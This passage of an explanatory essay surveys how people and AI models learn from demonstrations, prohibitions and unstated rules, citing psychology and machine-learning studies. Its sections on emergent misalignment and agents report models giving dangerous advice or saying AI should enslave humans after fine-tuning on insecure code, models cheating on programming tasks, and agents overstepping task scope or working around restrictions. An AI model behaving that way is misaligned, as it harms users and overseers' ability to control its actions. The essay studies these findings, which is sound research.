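This limit grows in proportion to $eT^2$. For the same numbers it is 50.5 points, but the exact average loss is about 37, because mistakes after the first make no further difference. Over ten steps, the copier that recovers loses 0.1 points on average, and the one that doesn't loses 0.5. Making the task ten times longer therefore multiplies the recovering copier's loss by 10 and the other's by about 70.

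One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert say what she would have done in each situation it reaches. Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called DAgger, in 2011. When the car drifts towards the ditch, it now gets an example of how to steer back, which it would not learn from being told only "wrong". If the expert could recover from any single mistake while losing at most $\mu$ points, the average loss is at most about $\mu eT$, or 3 points when $\mu$ is 3. Corrections help much less if a single mistake can send the car over a cliff.

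Seeing someone else's mistakes may not speed up learning. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning from other's mistakes?*, showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a tube with a trap in it. Those who saw the demonstrator fail as well as succeed learned no faster than those who saw only successes, although the task was hard for both groups.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap between plain imitation and imitation with corrections is smaller than researchers had thought. The older analysis put an upper limit on the chance of a mistake at each step and assumed that any mistake could ruin the rest of the run. Foster and colleagues studied training with the loss $-\log \pi$, the usual one in supervised fine-tuning, and put an upper limit on the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. Suppose there are enough demonstrations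 to bring this limit down to 1%. With that many, the older analysis guarantees only a 1% chance of a mistake at each of the 100 steps. Under the new analysis, the copier has roughly a 1% chance of making any mistake during the run, so it loses about 1 point on average even if a mistake loses all 100 points.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the expert's behaviour, that it uses the same rule at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices are partly random, the loss can grow with $T^2$ again, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The theorem doesn't reduce the loss for a copier that errs at 1% of its steps, but it shows that training on long demonstrations can bring the error rate per step well below that. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copier did not fall further behind the expert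 on longer runs, after scores were adjusted for length. Foster and colleagues still expect corrections to help in practice, in ways that current theory does not capture.

### Copying bad examples

The demonstrators in all these cases were doing something worth copying, but Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave language models bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, sometimes giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were of this kind, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

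They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither control produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The second control shows that insecure code alone is not enough to produce it. A later section discusses how stated reasons change what a model learns.

The training gave these models positive examples of bad acts by presenting insecure code as the right answer. Nobody punished the models or told them what not to do, so odd generalization is not unique to prohibitions. Rewards can also cause it, as they did in Anthropic's models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere.

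The card game from the section on forbidden examples suggests one reason for the effect. "Write insecure code" and the broader rule "harm the user" both fit every training example, and the broader rule may also be easier for a model to learn. Anna Soligo and colleagues could keep a model's bad advice within one subject, but only by adding a penalty for changes in its answers on other subjects, which supplied the information missing from the examples.

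The model's state before fine-tuning also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before fine-tuning, and could predict from this how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried several training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but misbehaved less elsewhere, and found no clear case.

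Another explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model towards a different character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes earlier work that compared a model's internal activity when told to be evil with its activity when told to be kind, and found that narrow fine-tuning moved models in the "evil" direction. The paper objects to treating models like people and looks for the cause in how similarly the model already represents the training examples and the test questions. The two explanations are compatible, since a model might represent insecure code and cruel advice similarly because the same sort of character would write both.

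The effect appears in many models. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and found the effect even in models with half a billion parameters. But it also depends on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misbehaviour but questioned earlier reports that a little training on good examples quickly removes it. Most of that recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length.

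The rates also depend on the scoring. Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate for identical answers can change substantially with a different judge or cut-off, so the 20% and 40% above are not directly comparable. The usual score also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, so the paper pairs each harmful training set with a similar harmless one and measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, alongside ability, coherence and refusals. It leaves the cause of the broad generalization as an open question.

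## Prohibitions stated in words

A sentence can state a rule before anyone has broken it, which can save the many lessons a learner might need to work out the rule from examples. An explanation can also work when punishment has failed, as in the pirate game.

But a rule of the form "do not do X" creates two difficulties. The learner has to keep X in mind to recognise it, and then hold it back. The rule also leaves open what to do instead. Telling a child to wait in the garden until dinner avoids both difficulties and protects the chicken as well as telling them not to touch it. Psychologists have studied the first difficulty mainly by asking people not to think about something, and machine learning researchers by forbidding models to use certain words.

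### The white bear

In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to "try not to think of a white bear" and to ring a bell whenever the bear came to mind. People could not suppress the thought completely. When Wegner then told them to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than people who had not suppressed it first. Psychologists call this increase the rebound effect.

Wegner explained the difficulty of not thinking about a white bear with two mental processes. One takes effort and searches for other things to think about. The other takes almost no effort and keeps checking whether the thought of the bear has returned, which keeps that thought easily accessible. If a person is tired or busy, the search weakens but the checking continues, so trying to suppress the thought should backfire.

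Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested this idea by combining 31 studies that compared suppressing a thought with deliberately concentrating on it. They measured each difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with no other task had the thought much less often when they suppressed it than when they concentrated on it ($d = -1.38$). People who also had to do something like memorise a number or work under time pressure had it more often when they suppressed it ($d = 0.34$). The rebound after suppression ended was small ($d = 0.19$), and it was not statistically significant after a correction for possible bias from small studies.

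The large negative effect is unsurprising, since the other group was trying to think of the bear. The backfiring is harder to interpret, because busy people also find it difficult to concentrate on a bear. Wang and colleagues explain that the effect arises partly because suppressors have the thought more often and partly because concentrators have it less often. The backfiring therefore doesn't show that busy people would have been better off without any instruction.

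The rebound has not held up well either. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate rebound. But Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reports that the effect was reversed in 18% of the cases in that analysis and 46% of those in the 2020 meta-analysis.

A different kind of experiment suggests that suppression can work well. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try to keep the second out of mind. On a later surprise test, they remember these second words less well than words whose partners they had not seen again. Niczyporuk describes this result as well replicated in healthy people, whether they block the word or think of something else instead.

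Wegner's instruction not to think of a bear left participants to choose how to do it. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* points out that they might block out all thoughts, picture a pink elephant or repeat a tune, and that these strategies differ in how much effort they take and how well they work. In a second experiment, Wegner's group told some people to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind, and their rebound was smaller. Some failures may also come from reactance, the urge to resist being told what to do. According to *Taming the white bear*, people suppress thoughts better when they face less of the pressure that provokes reactance.

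Being told not to think of a white bear is an extreme case, though, because the thought itself breaks the rule, while a child told not to take any chicken can think about it and still obey.

### Plans that name a replacement

People who want to change their own behaviour can choose how to word the rule. An *implementation intention* is a plan worded "If I am in situation Y, then I will do Z". *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which such plans had a medium-to-large average effect on whether people reached their goals ($d = 0.65$). The usual explanation is that the plan makes the situation easier to notice and links it to a particular act. For example, "If I pass the bakery, I will eat the apple in my bag" links the bakery to eating the apple. A plan worded as a prohibition, such as "If I pass the bakery,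 I will not buy a bun", may instead strengthen the link between the bakery and buns.

In 2011, Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues compared plans not to eat an unhealthy snack with plans that named a replacement. Plans not to eat the snack could make it come to mind more readily and even lead people to eat more of it, while the replacement plans did not have these effects. This is better evidence about wording than the white bear experiment, because the rule was about an action rather than a thought and one version supplied an alternative.

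Other evidence on eating is less direct. In a separate review, Adriaanse's group found that if-then plans did more to add healthy food to people's diets ($d = 0.51$) than to reduce unhealthy food ($d = 0.29$). *Motivational communication skills to improve motivation and adherence in cardiovascular disease prevention* reports the same pattern but adds that some of the results for healthy eating may be inflated. Self-reports could be one reason. A different meta-analysis, described in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, found effects of up to 0.77 on self-reported health behaviour but no more than 0.37 on objectively measured behaviour. Comparing healthy with unhealthy eating also mixes up a plan's goal with its wording. A plan to eat an apple instead of a bun aims to reduce unhealthy eating but names an act to perform.

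### Why small children obey "don't" before "do"

Small children seem to find "don't" easier to follow than "do", which would be surprising if prohibitions were especially awkward to follow. Infants begin to hold back from touching things at about 8 to 10 months, according to *Don't touch*, and in their second year they can do so at a parent's request.

Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, observed 108 children with their mothers at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. For the "do" task, the researchers spilled many toys on the floor and the mother asked the child to put them away, which took up to ten minutes. For the "don't" task, the mother told the child not to touch some very attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach. The children found the "do" task much harder at every age.

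However, the two tasks differ in much more than the wording. Tidying up is dull and requires continuous effort, whereas a child can obey the prohibition just by leaving the shelf alone. The room with the shelf also offered other things to do instead, including a snack, a game and a present to open. In about 25 minutes there, the 14-month-olds paid attention to the forbidden toys in an average of fewer than nine half-minute periods. The researchers scored obedience only in those periods, so time spent on the distractions did not count as obedience, but the distractions probably made obeying easier.

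The study therefore compares restraint with sustained effort. The prohibition "Don't leave any toys on the floor" would be as tedious to obey as the original request, and the positive instruction "Keep your hands in your lap" would keep children from touching the shelf. To test the effect of wording, researchers would have to give some children a prohibition and others a positive instruction for the same task.

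Restraint and effort also seem to draw on partly different abilities. Children who did well at one "don't" task tended to do well at later ones, but not necessarily at "do" tasks. Fearful children obeyed more eagerly than others, mostly when they had to leave something alone.

Kochanska and colleagues also tested whether the children followed the rules on their own. The mother moved away, and the child had to finish tidying or leave the shelf alone for eight minutes. Children who had embraced a rule while she was there, for instance by looking at the toys and saying "no touch", were more likely to follow it alone, but those who had stopped only when she intervened were not. So a prohibition that depends on reminders can seem effective while the person giving them is present and fail once that person leaves.

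### Telling a language model not to use a word

A language model can obey a ban on a word only if the word is in its prompt, and words that have just appeared in a text are often more likely to appear again. A ban could therefore backfire roughly as Wegner described.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model had to reply with one word, first without restrictions and then with an instruction not to use the natural answer. (These are the results of a corrected version, for which Rana reran every experiment.)

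Rana measures how strongly a prompt calls for the forbidden word by the probability that the model would answer with it if nobody had forbidden it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{end} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the ways of writing the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The second factor is the probability that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" does not count. Rana calls $P_0$ *semantic pressure*. With the ban in place, the model answered each prompt 16 times:

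| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| under 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

The ban roughly halved the use of the most natural words. To find out why it failed, Rana recalculated the forbidden word's probability with the ban in place and looked at the 624 prompts for which the model's top answer still contained that word. In 27% of these failures, the ban had made the word more likely, which suggests priming. In 40%, it had lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not by enough. In the other 33%, it had barely changed the probability. So in most failures, the ban suppressed the word too little or hardly at all.

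Priming mattered most for words the model was unlikely to use anyway. Rana's averages imply that the ban raised the forbidden word's probability by up to about one percentage point overall in the group where the word was least likely, and lowered it by about 56 points in the group where it was most likely. Forbidding a word therefore helps when the model was likely to use it, but may be pointless or slightly harmful when it wasn't.

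Rana measured attention, which controls how much information the model takes from each earlier word. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this imbalance cannot explain why the model fails in some cases and not others.

The difference appeared in roughly the last six of the model's 28 layers, where some components push towards the natural answer and others push against it. Rana replaced the activity in these layers with activity recorded without the ban. In successes, this made the forbidden word more likely, as expected if the ban had been suppressing it. In failures, it made the word less likely, which suggests priming. However, the test used equal numbers of prompts from each level of pressure, which gave far too much weight to lower-pressure failures, where priming is common. Prompts with a pressure of 80% or more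 account for 70% of all failures but only about a fifth of those tested.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for a rebound in nine open models. The prompts introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was usually more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest texts. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the largest models tested, showed little or no such effect.

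Calling this a rebound is questionable. The main measure compares a recent ban with the same ban much further back, rather than with no ban. A word that appeared recently might be more likely even if the instruction had been to mention it. The ban also still applied when Mann and colleagues measured the effect, whereas Wegner's rebound came after people were free to think of the bear.

### Bans that leave other options

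Rana's task is unusually hard in one respect, because it bans the only single word that names the capital of France and so leaves no good answer. Most real prohibitions leave plenty of acceptable options, as in the party game Taboo, where a player has to describe a word without using it or any word on a list.

In *Don't Say It!* (2026), language models played this game. Without knowing the list, gemma-3-4b-it avoided all the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions. When it knew the list, it followed the rules 98.5% of the time in one setting and 96.4% in another. It is smaller than Rana's Qwen model, so size alone cannot explain why the Qwen model did so much worse. Having other ways to complete the task may have made the difference, although the two experiments also used different models and words.

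Reasoning before answering also helps. gpt-oss-20b followed the rules 92.3% of the time with reasoning on and 72.2% with it off. A model that reasons can detect a forbidden word in a draft and look for another.

Programmers often give models more practical bans, such as not using a particular software library. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, checked 247 runs in which models wrote programs under such rules. The models followed 99.8% of the rules that agreed with their habits and 90.5% of those that went against them. Writing the rules in a compact code instead of full sentences made no detectable difference.

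Tang remarks that "use X" appears easier to follow than "do not use Y", but did not test this, and one of the results counts against it. In one task, the rules required the models to style a web page with CSS Modules, which keep the styling in a separate file. The models used their default method instead in 17 of 21 runs, though another rule required a single file, which made this one harder to follow. A strong habit can apparently override a positive instruction as well as a prohibition.

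In a further experiment, Anthropic's Opus had to follow eight rules that went against its usual way of programming, each in nine runs. It followed seven of them in every run but broke the eighth in all nine. That rule banned urllib, a standard Python toolkit for working with the web, and named a lower-level tool to use instead. Opus used that tool to make connections but still used part of urllib to split up web addresses, which the replacement cannot do. This fits the idea that a ban fails where it offers no replacement, though Tang also suggests that a ban on a whole toolkit is easier to break than a narrower one.

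The Opus experiment is also the only one of these to test a frontier model on bans that went against its usual behavior. It suggests that strong models obey most prohibitions but can still consistently break a particular one. Rana's study and the one by Mann and colleagues tested models with at most about 20 billion parameters, so their results cannot show how often the strongest models of late 2026 use a forbidden word. The rate is probably well below Rana's 44%, since frontier models usually reason before they answer.

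### Positive and negative principles

Developers also use written rules to train models. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle, and developers then train a model on these choices. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether such principles should describe wanted or unwanted behavior.

The model Llama-3-8B first used 185 principles, one at a time, to choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations for which people had already picked a favourite. It chose the human favourite more often with positively worded principles than with negative ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. If a negative principle leads it to the favourite 56% of the time, the odds are 56 to 44, and multiplying them by 1.27 raises the rate to about 62%. The advantage is therefore about six percentage points, less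 than the paper's "27% more likely" suggests.

Then they fine-tuned a model on choices guided by the 58 principles of an Anthropic constitution. For each principle, Llama-3-8B judged whether the fine-tuned model or the original responded better to each of 300 requests. This time negative principles did better. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were negative, and eight of the ten with the lowest were positive.

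These results need not conflict, because a rule can be easy to follow without being a good guide to what people like. The principle against giving the impression of medical expertise matched the human preference 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance, yet it had the second-highest win rate after training, at 62%.

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models did better on negative principles because these were more specific, while many of the positive ones were abstract, such as putting humanity first. Some of their results support this, but others do not:

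| The response should be or do the following | Wording | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| be least threatening or aggressive | negative | 63% |
| not give the impression of medical authority | negative | 62% |
| be "most harmless, helpful, and honest" | positive | 58% |
| show less desire for power and control | negative | 58% |
| be least racist, sexist and discriminatory | negative | 35% |
| be "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" | positive | 34% |
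| be friendly and socially acceptable | positive | 26% |
| show moral awareness without sounding condescending | negative | 23% |

Friendliness is hardly more abstract than a lack of desire for power, but its win rate is less than half as high. The labels are also rough, since the principle at the bottom combines a request for one quality with a prohibition on another.

The third and sixth principles in the table list the same three qualities in a different order, but their win rates differ by 24 percentage points. The fine-tuned model gave the same responses in both cases, so the difference must come from the judge. If reordering three adjectives can change the judge's verdicts this much, the win rates are weak evidence about either wording or concreteness.

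The subject of the principles is another possible cause. The training conversations were about avoiding harm, and many of the negative principles were about caution, so the model may have improved most at what it practised. It scored better than the original model on a test of exaggerated caution, so it had not just learned to refuse. To separate wording from subject, researchers would have to train models on the same principles in both forms, such as "be reliable" and "do not be unreliable", and use a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the order of the words.

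## What learners assume about acts no rule mentions

However a parent or developer words a rule, it leaves most acts unmentioned. A child told not to take food from the table before dinner still has to decide whether to take biscuits from the cupboard. No finite list of rules can cover everything a learner might do, so every learner needs some assumption about the acts the rules leave out.

The legal scholar John Mikhail describes two such assumptions, known as closure principles. Under *natural liberty*, an act is permitted unless a rule forbids it, and under *residual prohibition*, an act is forbidden unless a rule permits it. Both are logically compatible with almost any list of rules, but the form of the rules can suggest one or the other. Someone told "You can't play in the study" will probably assume that the kitchen is fine, whereas "You can play in the study" suggests that the kitchen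 is not.

### The farm with four barns

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, tested what people assume about acts no rule mentions, using invented rules for mice on a farm. Some people read two rules allowing mice into the red barn and the yellow barn, and others read two rules keeping mice out of them. Neither version mentioned the green barn. People who had read permissions tended to conclude that the green barn was forbidden, while those who had read prohibitions tended to conclude that it was permitted.

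Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults and gave another 40 adults rules about what mice must do. Everyone read that the mice's rule book contained only two rules. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average ratings of a visit to the green barn were:

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Permissible | Forbidden | Obligatory |
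|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Mice must visit | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The permission and prohibition groups gave nearly opposite answers. Stegall and colleagues conclude that the adults in the third group also assumed natural liberty, but the evidence is weaker. That group's average rating of 4.0 was not significantly above the middle of the scale. Individual ratings varied almost as much as the scale allows, so many people must have been fairly sure that the barn was permitted while others were fairly sure that it was not.

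People seem to infer that unmentioned acts are forbidden (residual prohibition) less reliably than they infer that such acts are permitted (natural liberty). *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) reports earlier experiments with 114 and 49 people in which only the groups taught prohibitions answered differently from chance. In a later experiment with 93 people, the permission and prohibition groups did differ strongly, and a third group, taught one rule of each kind, answered much more like the prohibition group. Nichols and Gaus also found that people taught mixed rules favored natural liberty, but people were less inclined to assume that an unmentioned act was permitted if it might do harm.

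### What a teacher's silence implies

One of the participants who explained their reasoning assumed that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that". The preschoolers in Bonawitz and colleagues' study reasoned the same way about the squeaking toy.

A short calculation shows how strong such evidence is. Let $p$ be the probability, before the lesson, that the green barn is forbidden. Suppose a teacher who lists prohibitions would mention a forbidden barn with probability $m$, and would never list a permitted one. If she doesn't mention the green barn, Bayes' rule gives

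$$P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{p\,(1-m)}{p\,(1-m) + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 0.8$, the probability falls from 50% to 17%. If the teacher instead lists permissions just as thoroughly, the same calculation gives a 17% chance that the green barn is permitted. A teacher who mentions barns haphazardly has a low $m$, so her silence is only weak evidence about whether a barn is permitted.

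If a teacher lists prohibitions and permissions equally thoroughly, her silence about an act should leave the learner at a 50% chance that it is forbidden, which would not explain why people prefer natural liberty after mixed rules. They may start out thinking that most acts are permitted, or they may expect teachers to mention prohibitions more reliably than permissions. If they expect her to mention 80% of forbidden barns but only 30% of permitted ones, the green barn has a 22% chance of being forbidden after a mixed list. After a list of permissions alone, the chance is 59%, which is close enough to 50% to explain why the permission groups in the first experiments did not differ from chance. The experiments did not measure these expectations, so this is only a possible explanation.

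The formula may also explain why potential harm matters. If an act looks harmful enough that $p$ starts at 0.9, the teacher's silence lowers it only to 0.64.

People rarely state rules against what is obviously wrong. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* that some beaches need a rule against nudity but none needs one against murder. If teachers would mention an obviously wrong act only one time in ten, their silence should lower a learner's estimate of the probability that it is wrong only from 90% to about 89%.

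Real lists of prohibitions are also likely to have gaps that nobody intended. Malle and colleagues showed 119 people pictures of everyday places, such as a library and a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what they were supposed to do, allowed to do or not allowed to do there. People listed an average of 6.4 things they were supposed to do but only 5.0 they were not allowed to do, and they agreed less about the prohibitions. A second experiment, which asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", had the same result. Malle and colleagues suggest that a prohibition often comes to mind only when someone considers doing the forbidden thing. A parent writing house rules may therefore leave out many prohibitions she would later insist on, while the child takes the list to be nearly complete.

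Even a carefully written rule book can leave out something everyone is supposed to know. In 1981, New Zealand's cricketers needed six runs from the last ball of a match against Australia to tie. The Australian captain told his brother to roll the ball along the ground, which made a six impossible. Officials ruled this was allowed, but the outcry eventually involved Australia's prime minister.

Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits a changing society better, because people can try new things without waiting for a rule that permits them. The research on avoidance supports part of this argument, but trying things out is a poor way to learn if one mistake can do lasting damage. Some philosophers, including Rainer Forst, also object that a general presumption of liberty needs its own moral justification.

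### Younger children and the word "don't"

Stegall and colleagues told a simpler version of the farm story to 103 children aged four to six. The children heard that going into the red and yellow barns was "okay", "not okay" or something mice "have to" do, and then answered two questions about a mouse called Marky:

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn is okay | Marky has to go in |
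|---|---|---|
| Okay | 11 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Not okay | 25 of 35 | 13 of 35 |
| Have to | 10 of 33 | 7 of 33 |

Most children answered like adults after permissions and prohibitions, although the result for permissions narrowly missed statistical significance. After hearing what mice have to do, most children concluded that the green barn was not okay, but adults were divided.

Among the children taught prohibitions, older ones were more likely to accept the green barn. The later article *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), with 115 adults and 120 children, reports that children taught prohibitions tended to assume the unmentioned act was forbidden until they were five. A four-year-old told "Don't go in there" may therefore stay out of many other places that the parent didn't mean.

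One reason may be that young children are generally strict about norms. Stegall and colleagues cite work in which three-year-olds inferred a rule from an action even though nobody had stated one. Or younger children may treat the two barns as examples of a forbidden kind of place, rather than as a complete list. The players in the bean game inferred something similar when they classified most unfamiliar beans as bad. They had no reason to think that anyone had chosen the bad beans to show them where the danger ended. An adult reading a rule book has reason to think the listed cases were chosen that way, and so can conclude from two bad cases that the rest are allowed. That would explain why punishments tend to make learners too cautious about new cases, while written prohibitions can make them too confident.

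The adults' answers may also depend on culture. Stegall and colleagues suggest that adults in societies with stricter norms might be more inclined to think that a duty to do one thing rules out doing other things.

### From a few violations to a narrow rule

People also learn rules by seeing someone get into trouble and working out which rule that person broke. Suppose a girl sees her brother scolded for taking chicken from the table. The rule might only forbid taking the food, or it might also forbid letting the dog take it. Psychologists call a rule *act-based* if it only forbids deliberately causing an outcome, and *consequence-based* if it also forbids allowing the outcome to happen.

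In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that learners have a good statistical reason to prefer the narrow rule. If the wide rule were in force, the girl should sometimes see a scolding for letting the dog take food. Suppose such cases would make up half of all scoldings under the wide rule. One scolding for taking food is then twice as probable under the narrow rule, and three in a row are eight times as probable. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should be 67% sure of the narrow rule after one scolding and 89% sure after three. This is the *size principle*, by which examples favour the smallest category that contains them all, and it also helps explain how people learn the meanings of words.

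In their experiments, however, people inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone deliberately causing the outcome. The size principle alone gives only moderate support for such a rule after one example, so people probably expected one from the start. If the girl was already 80% sure that household rules are act-based, one scolding would make her 89% sure.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, asked whether this expectation could come from experience with other rules. People who had learned three consequence-based rules were more likely to interpret a new rule as consequence-based than people who had learned three act-based rules. The effect was stronger after three consequence-based rules than after one. In a third study, people who had seen examples of laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered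 accidents.

These results show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, so people could still have an innate preference for act-based rules. In *Rational rules*, a book on moral learning, Nichols explains both this preference and the principle of natural liberty through general methods of statistical learning. But the experiments cover only simple rules. Children eventually also learn when self-defence excuses a blow and what counts as carelessness, which are harder to infer from a few violations.

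The inference also depends on which examples the learner sees. If the parents object equally to both acts but usually notice only the missing chicken, the girl will see too few scoldings for letting the dog take food. She may then settle on the narrow rule and, assuming natural liberty, conclude that she can leave the dog alone with the chicken. A single scolding for letting the dog take food would correct this mistake, because the narrow rule does not cover that case.

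### Whether language models fill the gap the same way

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether language models choose between the closure principles as people do. An experimenter could give a model a list of permissions for one task and a list of prohibitions for another, then record what it does when an unlisted act would help. Asking the model about mice and barns would be a weaker test, because its training data may include descriptions of the original experiment.

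Language models may not apply even simpler relations between rules consistently. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best models it tested were often inconsistent in inferences such as "you must" to "you may", and had particular difficulty reasoning with negation. Newer models may do better.

In an audit reported in *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a companion chatbot obeyed a list of banned words more closely than the purpose behind it. The chatbot's instructions forbade poetic language and named particular words. Those words became 9 to 15 times rarer than in text the model wrote without the instructions, but sensory words that were not on the list remained about twice as common as in its users' messages. The model may have treated the unlisted words as permitted, or it may have been unable to change its style. The audit covered only one open-weight model.

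Agents that can change files and run commands face the same problem with higher stakes. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and software on 2,208 instructions for maintaining computer systems. Many instructions were deliberately vague, referring for example to "the old one" when several objects fitted that description. The agents could act without asking for approval. They changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. Many of these errors involved guessing which object the user meant, so they don't show that the agents assumed natural liberty. But the agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared system, whereas people became more cautious about unmentioned acts that might do harm.

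Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude working around restrictions instead of stopping. An agent might do this if it assumed that all other routes were allowed when one was blocked.

Developers can set the closure principle themselves. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) treats it as a setting that depends on the kind of act, with residual prohibition more reasonable for sharing a user's information and natural liberty more reasonable for walking or sitting. Models seem to obey clear instructions about when to ask first. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models from five families received written policies that named the acts needing approval, and they acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 trials. But an instruction to ask before doing anything unlisted would be harder to follow,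 because the model would have to notice that an act was missing from the list.

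## Adding reasons to rules and examples

A reason can settle cases that a list of rules leaves open. If the mice in the farm story knew that the red and yellow barns were closed because cats slept there, they could check the green barn for cats. Reasons can also clarify a demonstration. A girl who watches her brother walk past the chicken learns more if he says he is leaving it for dinner. Prohibitions may therefore teach badly partly because they often come without a reason. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by teaching the same behaviour as a prohibition and as a demonstration, each with and without a reason. However, several experiments have varied the reasons while keeping much of the lesson the same.

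### The forbidden toy

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, studied 22 children aged about four. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then put the child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left for ten minutes. In the mild version he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart.

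No child played with the forbidden toy in either version, but their rankings afterwards differed:

| | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Experimenter took the toy away (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The last row shows that a toy becomes more attractive simply because it is out of reach. The severe threat did not counter this effect, while the mild threat made some children like the toy less.

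Aronson and Carlsmith explained this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. A child who wants a toy but leaves it alone needs a justification. A severe threat provides one, but after a mild threat the child may find one by deciding that the toy isn't much fun. OpenTextBC's *changing attitudes by changing behavior* applies a rival explanation to this experiment that doesn't involve discomfort. Children may work out what they like by watching what they do, much as they would work out what someone else likes.

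A numerical example illustrates the second explanation. Suppose a child thinks there is a 20% chance that the toy bores her. If it does, she will certainly leave it alone. If she wants it, she will leave it alone with probability 1 under the severe threat and 0.5 under the mild one. If she leaves it alone under the severe threat, she learns nothing and her estimate stays at 20%. If she leaves it alone under the mild threat, her estimate rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. In fact every child resisted the mild threat too, so an observer who knew this would have learned nothing from either version, but a four-year-old doesn't know what the other children did.

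The effect may last. When Aronson and Carlsmith asked again after 45 days, five of the 11 children who had first heard the mild threat ranked the toy lower than at the start, compared with two of the 11 who had first heard the severe one. That difference was not statistically significant. Jonathan Freedman tested behaviour instead of rankings in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). Children who had resisted a very desirable toy got a second chance to play with it several weeks later, with the threat removed. According to later accounts, about 30% of those who had heard the mild threat now played with it, compared with between two thirds and four fifths of those who had heard the severe one. Mark Lepper reported in 1973 that children who had resisted under a mild threat also cheated less at an unrelated game three weeks later, apparently because they had drawn a conclusion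 about themselves as well as about the toy.

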